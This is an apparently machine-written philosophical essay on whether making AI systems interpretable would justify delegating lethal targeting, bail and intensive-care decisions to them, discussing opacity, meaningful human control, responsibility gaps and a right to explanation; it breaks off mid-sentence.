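# Would Interpretability Make It Permissible to Delegate Grave Decisions to AI?

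## The question, and how to tell whether opacity is the real objection

People now use artificial intelligence systems in decisions about killing, imprisonment and medical care. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020) gives examples of outputs such as "bail is denied", "target identified and engaged" and the news that a donor organ will go to another patient. Many such systems are built with machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A system is usually called opaque to a person who cannot tell how it got from a particular input to a particular output. Often these systems are opaque to everyone, including their developers. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a system produces its outputs, and the word also covers the research that tries to increase it.

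People who oppose leaving grave decisions to AI often give opacity as their reason. If opacity is their real objection, the obstacle is largely technical, and good enough interpretability research would make it permissible to delegate decisions that now seem off limits. If they would also refuse a fully explained system, the research will not resolve their objection, and they should be asking for something else. Delegation here means letting a system's output settle what happens, without a person making their own decision in each case.

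### Three cases

In the first case, a drone patrols a combat zone, its software classifies people from sensor data, and it fires on a man classified as an enemy fighter. The drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapons system in Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), because it selects and engages targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. In the bail case, a man has been arrested for burglary. A system estimates how likely he is to flee or commit a violent crime before trial, and he stays in jail if the estimate is above a set threshold. In the hospital case, two patients need the last intensive-care bed. A system estimates how much each would gain from it, and the bed goes to the one with the higher estimate.

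Suppose in each case that the system is at least as accurate as the soldier, judge or doctor it replaces, and that the people who deploy it know this from its record. This sets aside the objection that a machine makes more mistakes than a person, which is a good reason not to use it but has nothing to do with opacity.

Real systems may well fail to meet this condition. One difficulty is that a system can be accurate about the wrong thing. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, recall a system that used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Such a system can be right about costs and wrong about who is ill, so accuracy has to mean accuracy on the question the judge or doctor was supposed to answer. Accuracy is also hard to establish, since a court never learns whether the man it jailed would have fled. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022),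 in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, similarly note that it may be difficult to find out whether the best applicant got the job.

Equal accuracy also does not settle every moral question. A person and a machine with the same error rate can make different errors, and the machine's may fall more heavily on one group. In the hospital, even a perfect forecast of who would benefit more would not settle whether the patient who arrived first has the better claim.

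### Degrees of delegation

Discussions of military AI usually sort systems by a person's place in "the loop", meaning the decision process. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the definitions Human Rights Watch published in 2012. With a human in the loop, a robot can deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and delivers force without human input. The same scale fits the bail case, where a judge could sign each detention order, a judge could have the power to reverse orders that otherwise take effect, or detention could follow automatically from the score.

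Only the last arrangement is delegation by design. The other two can become delegation in practice, as when a judge signs whatever appears on the screen without making their own decision.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe the same software in two settings. In the first, security services use an opaque system to flag threats, and it flags an unarmed person. A human reviews the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. In the second, the software is built into a weapon that engages whatever it flags, so the same mistake may kill. The software is equally opaque in both settings, and the mistake becomes lethal because no human checks it. On their account, opacity still contributes to the danger, because users who do not know what might trigger an error cannot restrict the weapon's use to avoid it.

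The loop is a crude measure, though. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects that it sets no threshold for how much a person must contribute, and that whether someone is in or on the loop depends on how the process is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Wood and Rebera add that people in or on the loop may understand the system poorly, may be too slow (nobody can intervene in a high-frequency trade), or may tend to go along with a machine's output, which is called automation bias.

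This is why people demand meaningful human control, which is human involvement that gives a person the knowledge, time and power to change what the system does. The best-known philosophical account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written partly in response to the fear of a "responsibility gap", where someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for doing so. It sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to be responsive to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", as quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study with physicians. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight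 of Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that the system must track good reasons, not whatever motivates the person in charge, so a drone that faithfully carries out a commander's grudge would fail the tracking condition.

Researchers disagree about how much explanation meaningful human control requires. Baum and colleagues read the 2018 account as allowing a system to satisfy tracking and tracing without explainability. They doubt that this works for fully autonomous systems, and want a person in the loop who has an explanation. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, the concept remains rather vague and contested in law.

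### Kinds of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and most later writers start from them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that machine learning produces at scale. In the bail case, the vendor may refuse to release its formula, or it may publish a formula that neither the defendant nor the judge can read. Even if everyone has the full model and an expert to help, they may still be unable to explain what it does in terms a person can follow. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which is about medicine, calls this third kind of opacity cognitive mismatch, because optimisation over very many variables does not resemble human reasoning.

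Burrell distinguished between sources of opacity because they need different remedies. Interpretability research mainly addresses cognitive mismatch, while a court order could end the vendor's secrecy. A simple statistical formula involves no cognitive mismatch. Górski (2026) observes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that anyone with some training can follow logistic regression, for example. So someone whose complaint is that a company hides its formula is not objecting to machine learning itself.

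In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same system can be opaque to the defendant and clear to an analyst. He uses "deep opacity" for cases where the analysts could not possibly know what the system might do. Wood and Rebera similarly distinguish systems that nobody could understand even in principle from systems that are too big to inspect or that their makers retrain before anyone has finished a review.

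### Three answers to "why?"

The word "explanation" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes the reasons that favour an action, the reasons that motivate the person who acts, and the facts that explain what the person did. For example, nothing justifies Othello in killing Desdemona. His motivating reason is her infidelity, which never took place, and his belief that she has been unfaithful explains the killing.

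For AI systems, it is useful to distinguish a causal explanation, a reason explanation and a justification. A causal explanation of why the bail system scored the man above the threshold describes what in the system and its input produced the score. The points for his two missed court dates and his age added up to more than the cut-off. For a neural network, the explanation would have to describe the network's internal computation. A reason explanation gives the consideration the decision was based on, which is that he has missed court twice and so may miss it again. A justification shows that this was a good reason to jail him. If he missed one date because he was in hospital, and a text message would get him to court next time, the justification fails even though both explanations are correct.

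All of this assumes the explanation is faithful, meaning it describes the computation that actually produced the output and is not just a plausible story.

One can doubt that a machine has reasons at all. Baum and colleagues propose a thin, functional notion of a system's reason as information that played a certain role in determining its output, with no awareness required. Anyone who finds this too thin will think that even a perfect causal explanation of the bail score contains no reason explanation. That is a respectable objection, but it is about what the system is, and more interpretability would only confirm it.

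Müller argues that people who ask "why?" about a refusal or a sentence want a justification based on reasons, not only a causal explanation. Górski holds that European credit law should be read the same way. A technical account of a credit score belongs to what philosophers of science call the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a result. The applicant needs the context of justification, which is the grounds on which the result can stand. Huang and Grote use "justification" more broadly, for the question of whether using a model on a whole population is defensible. A model's use can be justified in this broader sense without every individual decision being justified, since even a defensible policy of scoring defendants will still produce some indefensible detentions.

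### The full-explanation test

Given these distinctions, we can test the objection to delegating by asking whether it would still stand if people had a complete explanation of the system and the system's accuracy were unchanged.

"Complete" means that nothing is kept secret, the people concerned can follow the account, and the account is faithful and includes whatever reason explanation there is to give. It does not include a justification, because supposing the decision was good would assume much of what is in dispute. Holding accuracy fixed is artificial too, since in practice an explanation helps people find mistakes. But an objector who wanted the explanation only to catch mistakes cares about accuracy, and the test should show that.

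The first step in telling whether opacity is the real objection is to consider an opaque system with a known good record. Someone who would accept that system is using opacity as a proxy for unreliability. Huang and Grote point out that the standard way to establish reliability is to measure a model's performance on data it has not seen, which works whether or not the model is opaque. They also warn that models with excellent test results sometimes fail in the field, because conditions have changed or because the model relied on a misleading cue.

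If the objection survives the good record, we can suppose that we also have the explanation. If the objection then disappears, it was entirely about opacity. If it weakens, or loses one of its several grounds, opacity was part of it. If it is exactly as strong as before, opacity was irrelevant. That will presumably be the result for a person who thinks that no machine may kill a human being, which is roughly the dignity objection. The result may differ between the weapon, the jail and the hospital bed, or between two objections to the same weapon.

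The test has limits. People have to imagine something nobody has seen, and they may still privately distrust a system they have agreed to call accurate. Removing one objection also does not make delegation permissible, since others may remain.

A further question is whether explanation is necessary or sufficient for permissible delegation. If it is necessary, delegating without an explanation is wrong however well the system performs. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) comes close to this view when it calls opacity a defect of legitimacy. But where explaining each decision is infeasible, it accepts substitutes, such as published principles for the whole system and a channel for having decisions reviewed. Someone who thought explanation strictly necessary could not accept these. The view that explanation is sufficient needs conditions, because a rule that jailed every defendant of one religion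 would be very easy to explain. The serious version is that explanation is sufficient once a system is already accurate and lawful. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites Henin and Le Métayer, who disagree even with this version. They argue that explainability does not suffice for legitimacy and that decisions must be justifiable and open to challenge.

On the third view, explanation is useful only for its effects. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, a paper by the weapons campaign group Article 36, largely takes this view. It argues that opacity in a weapon makes it harder to predict outcomes and to hold anyone to account. If that is the whole concern, any other way to secure prediction and accountability would work as well, perhaps a smaller area of operation or a longer programme of trials.

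The full-explanation test bears most directly on whether interpretability is sufficient to make delegation permissible. To test whether it is necessary, one can imagine that the system stays opaque but everything else one could ask for is in place.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Whether explanations are useful is an empirical question. Experiments can test whether overseers catch more errors when they have explanations, and technical tests can check whether those explanations are faithful. Neither can establish whether a defendant is owed an explanation regardless of its effects. Philosophical argument can address that question by working out what a principle implies and testing it on cases, but it cannot establish how a tired judge will treat a risk score. The history of decision rules already in use shows what institutions and the public have tolerated. If people protest against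 a transparent rule, that is some evidence that transparency was not enough for them. It is weaker evidence of why they objected, because real rules differ in many ways at once.

Surveys on this question need careful interpretation. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI in bail decisions, notes that earlier work had found people averse to machines making moral decisions but had not controlled for interpretability. The aversion might come from the lack of explanations, or it might have another source and get worse when people learn that the machine can't explain its decisions. The study's participants thought that AI systems should justify their bail decisions to the same extent as human judges. A better design would vary only the explanation. This would show whether explanations change people's views, but not whether those views are right, since majorities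 have approved of many unjust punishments.

Public opinion matters more to some writers, who treat public acceptance as part of legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on research finding that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when the authority explains them intelligibly. But a soothing, false explanation might have the same effect, so people's willingness to accept a decision is a poor guide to whether they should.

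Law raises a similar difficulty. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to human intervention and a right to contest the outcome, and the later AI Act adds a right to an explanation for some high-risk uses. Legislators settle on such rules for many reasons, including cost, lobbying and what a regulator can enforce, and they may require explanations only because these are a cheap way to detect discrimination. Statutes can also be unjust. Still, they record what lawmakers asked for when they had to choose, and a law that requires a human even where an explanation is available suggests that its drafters were worried about something besides opacity.

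## Responsibility: would an explained system leave someone to answer for harm?

People who oppose delegation worry about responsibility gaps as well as opacity. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, writing about "learning automata", machines that keep changing their behaviour as they interact with the world. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) summarises his argument. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can know what it will do and can control it. Nobody has enough knowledge or control of a learning machine, so nobody is to blame when it does harm. Society must therefore either do without such machines or stop blaming people for what the machines do.

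In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons, in a paper called *Killer Robots*. It has four premises:

- Fighting a war justly requires that someone bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
- The programmer is not responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does, because the programmer cannot foresee the choices it will make.
- The commander is not responsible either, because the commander's orders do not settle which targets it picks.
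- The weapon cannot be responsible, because a responsible agent must be open to punishment, and nobody can make a machine suffer.

Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons.

Knowing why a weapon fired could weaken the premises about the programmer and the commander, because those premises depend partly on ignorance about the weapon. It would not make it possible to punish the weapon, and it has no bearing on whether someone must be responsible for every death in war.

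Knowing how a system works is not enough to predict what it will do. A report for the United Nations by Arthur Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can predict exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, replies that this is equally true of soldiers sent into tunnels, and that we should ask whether we can predict what the drone would do in a given situation. A complete explanation would let the commander predict this, at least until the system learned something new. She might be unable to stop the drone once it was underground, but she decides whether to send it, and the more she knows about how it would behave, the more responsible she is for that decision.

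### A manager who disagrees with the machine

Baum and colleagues think the best remedy is often to keep a person in the loop and give that person a reason explanation of the system's recommendation. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects April, a Black applicant, on the advice of an accredited hiring system. He does not know that the system is biased against Black women.

Baum and colleagues think it is often unjustified to blame the people who built or bought the system. Many people contributed to it, and its bias may not show in its overall statistics, so perhaps none of them could have foreseen what it would do to April. It may even be the least biased system anyone could build, in which case its makers did nothing wrong. April would then be in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster, which Baum and colleagues find hard to accept when so many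 people contributed to her rejection.

Herbert is the obvious person to hold responsible because he made the decision, but he can't know that he is discriminating against April. On a widely held view, people are responsible for an action only under descriptions they are in a position to know. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. On this view, Herbert is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. An explanation might have shown him that the system was relying on her college and zip code. He might then have recognised a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and suspected discrimination.

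Herbert's position is worse if he and the system disagree. Suppose he has read the applications and put April in his top three for good but not conclusive reasons, such as her grades at Yale and her work experience abroad. The system leaves her out. Its choice may reflect bias, or the fact that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the system or overrules it. Baum and colleagues conclude that advice from an opaque system is pointless when Herbert agrees with it and undermines his responsibility when he doesn't.

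Herbert could go by the system's track record, and Baum and colleagues concede that this sometimes helps. This matters because the full-explanation test assumes a known good record. If Herbert knows that the system chooses better than he does, following it is not arbitrary, but he still can't know whether he is discriminating against April in particular. The good record makes his choice reasonable without making him responsible for the wrong she complains of, and if anything it makes her position worse by improving his excuse.

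Baum and colleagues also argue that some kinds of explanation would help Herbert more than others. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the system's explanation is that it would have recommended April if not for the bribe. Herbert couldn't tell from this whether the system treats the bribe as evidence of bad character or merely stops counting the Yale degree in her favour. He might agree with one and not the other. He could learn from a reason explanation which facts counted for or against April, how heavily, and which facts cancelled others.

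It is disputed whether any current method can explain a system's decisions by giving its reasons. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies to Baum and colleagues that explanation methods give causal explanations at best. On one family of views, a reason explanation cites the states that led someone to act, and it is unclear how any state of a black-box model could amount to treating a fact as counting in favour of something. On the other, a reason explanation shows what made a decision seem good from the decision-maker's perspective, which requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff worries that users who think they are getting reasons will rely on the system too much.

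Even if Graff is right about this, Herbert loses little. To discover the discrimination, he needs to know that April's college and zip code drove the ranking, and he could learn that from a causal explanation. The objection matters more if we want the system itself to give an answer. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues against treating human and machine decisions as equally opaque. People tend to hold themselves to the reasons they give for their decisions, but printing out a reason puts no such pressure on a program.

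A more basic limit of this case is that Herbert still makes the decision. If the company removed him and let a fully explained system reject applicants automatically, nobody would be there to use the explanation. So the argument supports taking advice from an explained system, but not delegating the decision to it. Baum and colleagues do allow that it might be right to accept a responsibility gap in some cases, such as if self-driving cars were clearly safer than human drivers and emergencies left no time to hand over control. They do not extend this to lethal weapons, where they believe the stakes are too high, but they say so only in a footnote. Their view isn't obvious, because if an autonomous weapon spared many civilians, the high stakes would also be a reason to use it.

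In *Is Explainable AI Responsible AI?* (2025), Isaac Taylor of Stockholm University finds significant limits to how far existing techniques for explaining AI could close the responsibility gap, even if the gap exists because people don't know how a system will behave in future. He concludes that keeping people responsible may require different techniques in different circumstances, and perhaps new ones.

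LIME, a method that Baum and colleagues discuss, explains a single output by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behavior on similar inputs. Herbert might learn a good deal about April's ranking this way, but little about how the system treats applicants unlike her. A commander deciding whether to launch a weapon needs to know how the weapon will treat people it has not yet encountered.

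### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think responsibility involves more than being open to blame. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, and they hold that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing these gaps.

Culpability, or blameworthiness for wrongdoing, depends on what a person intended, knew or could control. An explanation of an AI system can remove the excuse that nobody could have known, but it may come too late or be clear only to a few experts.

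Even with a complete and timely explanation, nobody would be to blame for some harms. Suppose the makers of a bail system know exactly what kinds of mistake it makes, but every change they try produces worse ones. They can no longer plead ignorance, but they may well be justified in using the system. A man who stays in jail because of one of these mistakes still has nobody to blame. So explanation would make somebody at fault for some harms that were previously nobody's fault, while other harms would become risks that somebody knowingly and perhaps rightly accepted.

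Moral accountability is the ordinary duty to explain one's reasons to others. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. A full explanation of the system's output would mostly solve this problem. The doctor could tell the family of a patient denied the last intensive-care bed which facts favoured the other patient. But if the system allocated the bed and she never weighed those facts, she would be reporting on the system rather than giving her own reasons.

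Officials also owe explanations to bodies such as parliaments and courts, which can question them and impose consequences. This public accountability weakens when software shifts discretion from the official who deals with a citizen to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not say why their systems for allocating welfare benefits in some US states had failed. A complete explanation would by definition end the secrecy, but it would not bring the contractor before a legislature or give the legislature any power over the contractor.

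Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a technology manager who sincerely believes that the social effects of her products are not her concern, and soldiers who know the law but have not learned to resist pressure to misuse a weapon. Explanation helps least with this kind of responsibility. It gives these people better information, but they do not see their duty or cannot act on it. Explanation could even do harm. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) warns that explanations generated after a decision may make the system itself look blameworthy and draw attention away from its developers. Experiments on public blame can test this.

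### Answering for a system nobody understands

If explainability is not necessary for responsibility, someone must sometimes be able to answer for an opaque system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a commander who sends a weapon on a mission knowing that it is unpredictable, and it unlawfully kills civilians. That knowledge makes her culpable, even though she doesn't know how the weapon works. This seems right for reckless deployments, but it doesn't show that a commander would be culpable if she used an opaque weapon with an excellent record, within the limits of its testing.

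Champagne and Tonkens proposed an arrangement in 2015 that would also cover her. A sufficiently senior person would accept liability in advance for whatever the weapons do, as a condition of holding the post. They compare this to a patient accepting some of the risks of surgery by consenting to it.

But blame implies fault, so accepting liability can't make the commander blameworthy if she wasn't at fault. If she was, she is to blame whether or not she accepted liability. Criminal law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault, but mostly for lesser offences that carry little stigma, whereas a conviction for killing civilians would carry a great deal.

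A more modest proposal is that people can take on answerability. Someone who helped build or use the system would commit to explaining what happened, apologising, and taking precautions against a repetition, and would from then on owe this to the victims. Defenders compare this to promising, which also creates a new obligation and gives another person control over it. They think victims have an interest in someone owing them an answer, because otherwise others treat their injury as mere bad luck.

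A person can agree to answer for a harm before or after it happens, and nobody has to pretend that a blameless commander is guilty. Because this is voluntary, it is possible that no one will come forward, although an army could make it a condition of command.

This obligation can exist even if no one understands the system, but an officer probably could not fulfil much of it without that understanding. If she has undertaken to explain why a weapon killed a man and does not know why it did, she can apologise to his family and give her reasons for launching it, but she cannot give them the explanation she owes. So interpretability could be of limited use in deciding whom to blame and still matter a great deal for answerability.

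Other philosophers deny that having nobody to blame is a serious problem. Simpson and Müller (2016, discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci) point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions. We accept that nobody is to blame in those cases, and they think we can accept the same for AI if its makers have reduced the risk as far as technology allows and have not neglected the risk to any individual.

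Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but they doubt that we know what counts as reasonable care for systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. They also object to letting engineers set that standard, and note that courts no longer rely only on doctors' opinions when judging medical negligence.

This reply is good for opaque systems but weaker for explained ones. Engineers can say what a reasonable precaution would be for a bridge because they understand fairly well why bridges stand up. A fully explained weapon would be more like a bridge in this respect, which would make Simpson and Müller's comparison more convincing.

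Some philosophers argue that responsibility for AI is abundant, because many people are responsible for the same harm. That is plausible for answerability, since the designer, the buyer and the commander all have something to explain. But it may not help a victim's family much if each of them refers the family to someone else.

### Does a commander need the explanation?

Wood argues that explainability matters less for weapons than armies and campaigners suppose. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, including missiles that home in on radar transmitters, which have been in use for decades. A soldier who uses one needs to know when it will work and when it won't, but does not need to be an engineer. Wood thinks something similar is true of more complex systems. He compares soldiers who have trained closely with a system to handlers of combat animals, who can predict an animal's behaviour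 without being able to explain it fully.

If a weapon operates without human oversight, an explanation is useless during the mission because nobody is there to read it. Before the mission, a list of everything that might affect the weapon's choices would be too long to help.

When a person does supervise the weapon, Wood worries that explanations could mislead them. He cites a case from Rudin (2019) in which a program produced heat maps showing which parts of a picture of a dog were relevant to its classification. The map offered as evidence for "Siberian husky" looked remarkably like the one for "flute". A soldier with a few seconds to decide might treat such a map as a good reason to fire. Armies might also come to think that anyone with general training can supervise any system that provides explanations.

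Some of these are complaints about bad explanations, which the full-explanation test sets aside. Wood's point about timing would hold even for perfect explanations. But he is mostly asking what helps a soldier use a weapon properly, and someone who has to answer for a death afterwards needs different things. Wood says that explanations are valuable to designers and to engineers investigating a malfunction. An inquiry into a wrongful death is largely that kind of investigation.

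Wood and Rebera argue that, by default, a commander should not use an opaque system. They treat her judgement as a finite resource that fatigue, stress and a large number of decisions can deplete. In their view, she should delegate to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before making all the critical decisions, and only if she can't give the work to subordinates or to a deterministic system.

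In their example, a commander can cope with the threat she faces but not with a second front as well. If one opens, she might let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles and drones while she keeps other decisions for herself. If she still has plenty of capacity for judgement left at the end of the day, she delegated unnecessarily. She should not use the system if she lacks even a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make.

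They hold that people can redistribute responsibility when machines take over a task, but can never eliminate it. This seems more like a demand on armies than proof that someone will always be to blame. Still, we can use the standard to fault a commander's decision to delegate, even if we don't know what happened inside the system.

A standard that depends on how much judgement the commander had left would be hard to apply at an inquiry, because only she knows that, and exhausted people are not good at assessing their own exhaustion. Wood and Rebera also grant that explainability can help her decide what limits to place on a weapon, so even on their account explainability has some bearing on whether she used the weapon responsibly.

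### One death, opaque and explained

Suppose a drone operating without human oversight mistakes a farmer carrying irrigation pipe for an enemy fighter and kills him. The drone's record is as good as a soldier's, and the commander used it in the kind of terrain where the army had tested it.

If the system is opaque, investigators can recover the video and the classification, but they can't explain how the software reached it. They can only suspect that the pipe caused the error. Neither the engineers nor the commander is culpable for this death. The engineers didn't know the system could make this mistake, and careful testing had not revealed it. The commander knew the drone would sometimes kill the wrong person, but she had no way to know it would mistake farmers with pipes for fighters.

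The commander must answer for launching the drone, and the officials who approved it must answer for giving her a weapon that nobody understood. They are also to blame if they rushed the trials or rejected a simpler weapon that would have worked. But nobody can tell the victim's family why the drone fired on him, and the army can't promise that it won't happen again.

Now suppose that everyone involved had a complete explanation of the software before the launch. They knew that it gives a lot of weight to long objects carried at shoulder height and tends to classify men carrying them near fields at dusk as fighters. The drone makes the same mistakes as before.

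A commander who sends the weapon over farmland in the irrigation season now knows that she is exposing farmers to a weapon that is likely to mistake them for fighters, and she is culpable unless she can justify it. The engineers are culpable too if they could have corrected the fault and didn't. If she can justify it, perhaps because every alternative would have killed more civilians, nobody is culpable, but she can still tell the victim's family what risk she took with his life and why.

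An explanation that arrives only after the farmer's death does little to change who is culpable, since culpability depends on what people knew or should have known when they launched the drone. It does let the army tell his family what happened. If the drone kills a second farmer in the same way, the people who sent it out again can't say they didn't know this could happen.

No one decided to kill this particular man in any of these versions. A soldier who shot him, reasonably believing the pipe was a weapon, might not be culpable either, so the lack of a culprit is not unique to machines. But the family could ask the soldier what he saw and why he fired, and he could give his own reasons. With the explained drone, they can have an accurate account of what made it fire and a commander who answers for launching it. That would satisfy people whose objection was to opacity, but people who think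 the family is owed an answer from someone who looked at the farmer and chose to shoot will object just as much to the explained drone.

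## The right to explanation: what is owed to the person decided about

A man jailed because of a bail system's score may care more about why he is there and how he can get out than about who is to blame. Several philosophers think he has a moral right to an explanation, meaning that the court must explain the decision if he asks. They disagree about who else can ask and what the court must say, because they have different views of what is wrong with an opaque decision.

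### Speaking up for oneself

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. Her first real-life example is from Washington, D.C., which set out in 2009 to improve its schools and introduced a model for scoring teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs after low scores could not find anyone to tell them why.

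Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats rights as limits on the discretion of people in power. Such a limit amounts to a right if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has a tolerable cost. Her argument then goes as follows:

- People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which is the ability to influence the rules they live under, to plan their behaviour around those rules, and to get mistakes corrected.
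- This interest is especially weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare offices. Punishment, for example, is legitimate only if people had a chance to learn the rules and keep to them.
- Opaque rules threaten this interest, whether they are in software or in a bureaucracy.
- Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
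- Institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.
- So people have a right to explanations.

The claim that explanations work better than other information can be challenged. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency that enforces employment law, with one piece of evidence and no explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that her credit score cost her a job is unlikely to know that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is probably a bad measure. She needs to know the employer's reason before she can dispute it.

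Vredenburgh wants institutions to state their rules in general terms and give the main reasons for them, which she calls a normative explanation. Unlike a reason explanation, it includes the institution's case for its rule, though that case may be a poor one. She does not ask for an account of what happened inside the software in each case. She does want causal explanations that tell people what they can do to meet the rule, such as what tends to make borrowers repay their loans.

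The Australian government's system for detecting welfare overpayments shows how general information about a system can be enough to contest its decisions. The system spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned none. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could dispute their debt notices without knowing how the software had processed their own files.

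Many people could not use even a simple explanation without help, so Vredenburgh adds a right to free help from experts, who would do some of what welfare caseworkers do. When a process is so complex that any simple statement of its rules would be inaccurate, she tolerates rough explanations more readily if the process distributes benefits. If the stakes are high and it distributes harms or things people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to comply.

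A bail system is in the second group. With an explanation, the man could point out that he attended one of the hearings he supposedly missed, and he could make sure to attend the next one, though he could do nothing about his age. The patient who needs an intensive-care bed is in a weaker position, because she can hardly plan her life to benefit more from intensive care. Her interest in self-advocacy is mostly in correcting errors in her record and having had some say in the rule.

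On Vredenburgh's account, an explanation alone does not make it permissible to delegate these decisions, because it is useless without a way to appeal. People also need the explanation to know whether they have grounds to appeal. If the court provides both, her argument gives no further reason to object to the system making the initial decision, but it leaves open whether a person must hear the appeal.

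### Legitimate power

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, is concerned more with the public in whose name the court jailed the man than with the man himself. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot shape yours. AI concentrates this power. For example, the head of a company that sells risk scores can now influence bail decisions across many US jurisdictions by telling the engineers which definition of fairness to use. In the past, an individual could do that only through legislatures and courts.

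Lazar holds that people with power must normally use it for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have the right to use it, which he thinks comes from the authorisation of the people subject to it. He argues that the last two conditions cannot be met in secret. Suppose a town picks 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only the constables, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. She was selected, but you cannot find this out, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any authority over you. Similarly, he argues that officials are not treating citizens as equals if the citizens cannot tell whether they are being treated that way.

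Officials must therefore be able to explain their decisions and the software they use to make them. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules a system applies, what data its makers trained it on, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and who authorised whom to build it. Officials need to explain a decision only when the community asks, and an explanation of the whole system will sometimes be enough.

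Lazar's argument comes closest to permitting delegation. He holds that power is permissible if it is used for good ends, through proper procedure and with proper authority. A bail system could apparently meet all three conditions without a judge deciding each case. Lazar does not draw this conclusion, and he says that people facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and defend themselves, which would require some kind of hearing.

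Explanation lets citizens check whether power is legitimate, but it cannot make that power legitimate. For example, citizens might learn that a system lacks authority because a contractor changed the law while turning it into code. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* applies a similar point to Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The Board's reasoned opinions may improve how Meta uses its power over public debate, but they do not show why Meta should have that power.

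### Trust

Kim and Routledge wrote *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* while lawyers were disputing whether European data protection law already contained such a right. They are mainly concerned with businesses, and they start from the premise that a company normally needs people's informed consent to process their personal data. With machine learning, the company cannot say in advance everything it will do with the data or what the software will infer, so nobody can be fully informed when they consent. By asking for consent anyway, the company invites people to trust it in situations that neither side can foresee, much as someone who makes a promise invites trust. That trust is reasonable only if there is evidence that the company will answer for what it does. Kim and Routledge think a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is such evidence.

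They conclude that people have a right to two kinds of explanation. Someone the company has harmed has a right to a remedial explanation, which covers what happened, why, and who must put it right. They add that a genuine apology includes an explanation. People whose data the company uses also have a right to an updating explanation, even if it hasn't harmed them, so that they can decide whether to keep trusting it.

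One of their examples is Jamie Hansson, who applied for an Apple credit card in 2019. Her husband got a credit limit twenty times higher than hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge use a simple model to show what the company might have told her. Suppose the score for applicant *i* is a weighted sum,

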